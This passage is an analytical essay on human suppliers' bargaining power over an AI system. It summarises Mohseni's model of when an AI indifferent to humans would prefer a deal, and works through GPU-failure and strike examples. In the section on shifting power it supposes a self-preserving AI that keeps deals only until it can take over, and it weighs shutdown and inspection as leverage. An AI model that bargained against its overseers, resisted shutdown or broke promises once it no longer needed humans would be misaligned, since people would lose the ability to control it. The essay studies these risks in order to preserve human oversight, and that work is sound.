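Suppliers who can threaten to refuse may still get a poor deal. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. Humans receive a share x, and the AI keeps 1 − x. If humans get a share of at least x̄, they can sustain the labor, institutions and infrastructure that make the AI fully productive. If they get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could with the same resources. A θ of 0 means the AI depends completely on humans, and 1 means it does not need them.

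Suppose the AI does not care about humans, and they cannot harm it. With no deal, it uses all the resources at productivity θ. With a deal, it uses 1 − x at full productivity, so it prefers the deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ. Humans, meanwhile, need more than some share x_h to be better off than they were before AI. A deal can benefit both sides only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

In Mohseni's example, AI makes each unit of resources s times as productive for humans, so they break even with a share x_h of 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need just over a tenth of them to come out ahead. If sustaining human labor and institutions takes a fifth of the resources, the AI prefers a deal only while it could produce less than 80% as much without humans as with them.

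If a campus received no new GPUs for ten years, its average computing capacity over that period would be about 86% of the original at a 3% annual failure rate and 66% at 9%. An AI that gave up 20% of its resources in exchange for parts would keep 80%, so it would do better to refuse the deal at the lower rate and accept it at the higher one. Over three months, it would do better to refuse at either rate, since almost all the GPUs would still work. This rough estimate counts only failed GPUs and ignores growth, but the campus clearly has a weaker bargaining position when its operator or AI plans further ahead.

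Humans could also keep leverage by threatening to do damage. Mohseni finds that if the AI no longer needs humans, a deal can leave them better off than before AI only if they could destroy more than a share x_h of the AI's maximum output. In the example with ten times the productivity, x_h is 10%. A strike that destroyed 10 units of output would meet this condition against an AI that could produce 50, since that is 20% of its maximum, but not against an AI that could produce 1,000, where it is only 1%.

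The model assumes that more capable AI becomes more independent and harder to damage, and Mohseni notes that new tasks for humans could keep appearing. Most of the results also treat humanity as a single bargaining party. Thousands of suppliers in different countries would probably do worse, because the AI could make separate deals with some of them.

A deal may also fail when the balance of power changes. An AI that expects to need humans less later cannot easily convince them that it will keep its promises, so they may prefer to act while they still can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that a deal with a self-preserving AI would last only until the AI can take over. Suppliers would therefore do better to use their leverage to secure something lasting, such as inspections or a reliable means of shutdown, than to accept payments that an AI could later stop.

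### What withholding costs

Cutting off a campus would harm people who had no part in the dispute. An accidental cooling failure once halted trading at CME, and deliberately cutting the cooling at a large AI campus could interrupt customer service, software development and medical work at the same time, especially if other campuses had no spare capacity. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares future AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

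European firms fear that the US could cut off their cloud services, according to ITPro, which cites a survey by the software company Proton in which 74% of respondents were concerned about losing access to services. If governments often threatened such cutoffs, customers would have good reason to look for suppliers outside their reach, and later threats would have less effect.

The collateral damage from a cutoff depends on how precisely suppliers can target it. A carrier can switch off one campus's wavelengths without disconnecting its other customers, but cutting the cable may disconnect whole towns. A water utility can close the valve to a campus's cooling towers and leave the supply for fire protection open.

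Refusing to supply a campus can also cost the supplier money. At US server prices, sellers that withheld 9,000 replacement GPUs a year would lose about $620 million in sales. While the present shortage lasts, they could recover most of that by selling the GPUs to other buyers. A small town whose largest water customer is the campus may have no other buyer for the water, and it would also risk losing tax revenue and jobs.

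A threat to cut off supplies is less believable when carrying it out would also hurt the side making it. An operator has good reason to doubt that a government would shut down AI services that its own hospitals and banks depend on, but much less reason to doubt that it would stop one campus from finishing a training run. Suppliers' threats are therefore most believable against individual campuses, but losing one campus may do little to hinder an AI system that can move its work to another site.
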